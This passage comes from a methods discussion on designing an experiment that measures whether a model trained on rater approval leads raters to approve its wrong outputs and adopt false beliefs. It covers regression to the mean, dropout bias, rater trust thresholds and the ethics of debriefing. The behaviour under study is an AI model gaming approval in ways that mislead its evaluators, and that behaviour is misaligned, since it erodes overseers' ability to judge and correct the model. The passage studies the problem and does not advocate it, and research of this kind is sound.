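If exposure to the trained model raises the false positive rate by 12 points among raters who were not asked the early questions and by nine points among those who were, the early questions reduced the effect by three points. This estimate would be rough, with about 73 raters in each of the four groups. The early questions still could not have affected the comparison among raters who answered only afterwards.

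### Extreme scores and missing raters

People who give an unusually high score once tend to give a more ordinary one the next time, even if nothing has happened in between. This is regression to the mean. If the average score is m and two scores by the same person have a correlation of r, then for someone who first gives x,

Expected second score = m + r × (x − m)

Zhang and colleagues found a reliability of 0.586 for scientists' ratings. At that reliability, someone who gives a 9 when the average is 6 would be expected to give about 7.8 the second time. Researchers who recruited only people with strong opinions could mistake that drop for a model's influence.

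The same thing can happen with outputs. If a pilot study picks the 20 errors that fooled the most people, some will have been picked partly by luck and will fool fewer people in the main study. Researchers should therefore choose both the right and the wrong outputs at random. They should also compare the two groups of raters with each other, rather than each group with its own earlier scores, because random assignment makes regression to the mean affect both groups equally.

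Random assignment does not prevent bias from dropout. Suppose that 15% of the raters exposed to the trained model leave, about the same share as in Ibrahim and colleagues' chatbot groups. If their approval rate would have been ten points lower than that of the raters who stay, the group's measured approval rate will be 1.5 points too high, which is a quarter of a six-point effect.

We could conclude very little from the experiment without assuming something about the missing raters. If 15% were missing from each group and the observed rates were 60% and 66%, the true difference could be anywhere from about −10 to +20 points. Recruiting 173 raters per group instead of 147 would make up for the smaller sample but would not remove this uncertainty.

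Preventing dropout therefore matters more than adjusting for it statistically. Researchers can keep the daily task short, pay a large part of the fee at the end, and invite people who stop early to take the blind test anyway. They should also limit the number of questionnaires, since each one gives participants another chance to leave. *Balancing Precision and Retention in Experimental Design* points out that the promised gains from repeated measurements assume that the design does not reduce the number of participants.

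### Learning from a better model

Training on approval may also improve a model, and raters may learn true facts from it. The raters' d′ would then rise, and they would answer the factual questions more accurately. The raters would have changed, but this would not be a failure, so the gold labels have to cover the belief questions as well as the outputs.

Trust is harder to judge, because lowering the bar for approval can be sensible. Suppose that 80% of a model's outputs are right. A rater with a d′ of 1.05 who approves 70% of right outputs and 30% of wrong ones reaches the correct verdict 70% of the time. If the same rater lowers the bar and approves 97% of right outputs and 79% of wrong ones, 82% of the verdicts are correct, even though the rater now misses most of the model's errors.

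Researchers could remove this reason for trusting one model more by giving both groups the same share of correct outputs during the two weeks. They could also tell everyone before the blind test that half of the outputs are wrong, so that a rater who still approves nearly everything would be making a mistake. Equal shares would make the exposure less like real use, so a company deciding whether to release a model might also want to test a group that sees the trained model's usual mix of outputs.

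### Giving people false beliefs

The experiment can succeed only if some raters might come to believe false things, so researchers have to choose topics on which an error would do little harm, and leave out health, money and personal relationships. They could also invent the subject matter, as Akbulut and colleagues did with their investment funds. A false belief about the history of an imaginary island, for example, would harm nobody. But raters couldn't check invented facts against prior knowledge or other sources, so the results might exaggerate what happens with real topics.

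To get informed consent, researchers should also tell raters that some of the answers will be wrong, but this warning may make them more careful than ordinary users. Both groups would get the same warning, so the comparison would still be fair, though the effect might be smaller than in real use.

The delayed test makes debriefing harder, since correcting a false belief on the day of the blind test would remove the effect researchers want to measure four weeks later. Researchers could correct false beliefs with practical consequences immediately and save only trivial or invented facts for the delayed test. Alternatively, they could debrief a random half of the raters immediately, which would also show whether the correction lasts.

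The debriefing should list each false claim that a rater saw, give the correct answer with a source, and ask the factual questions again afterwards. If it said only that the AI made mistakes, raters would not know which of their beliefs to give up. The rebuttals in the conspiracy experiments worked quickly, so there is some reason to expect the corrections to help. Researchers also have to send them to people who dropped out, who may have come to believe several of the false claims before they left.
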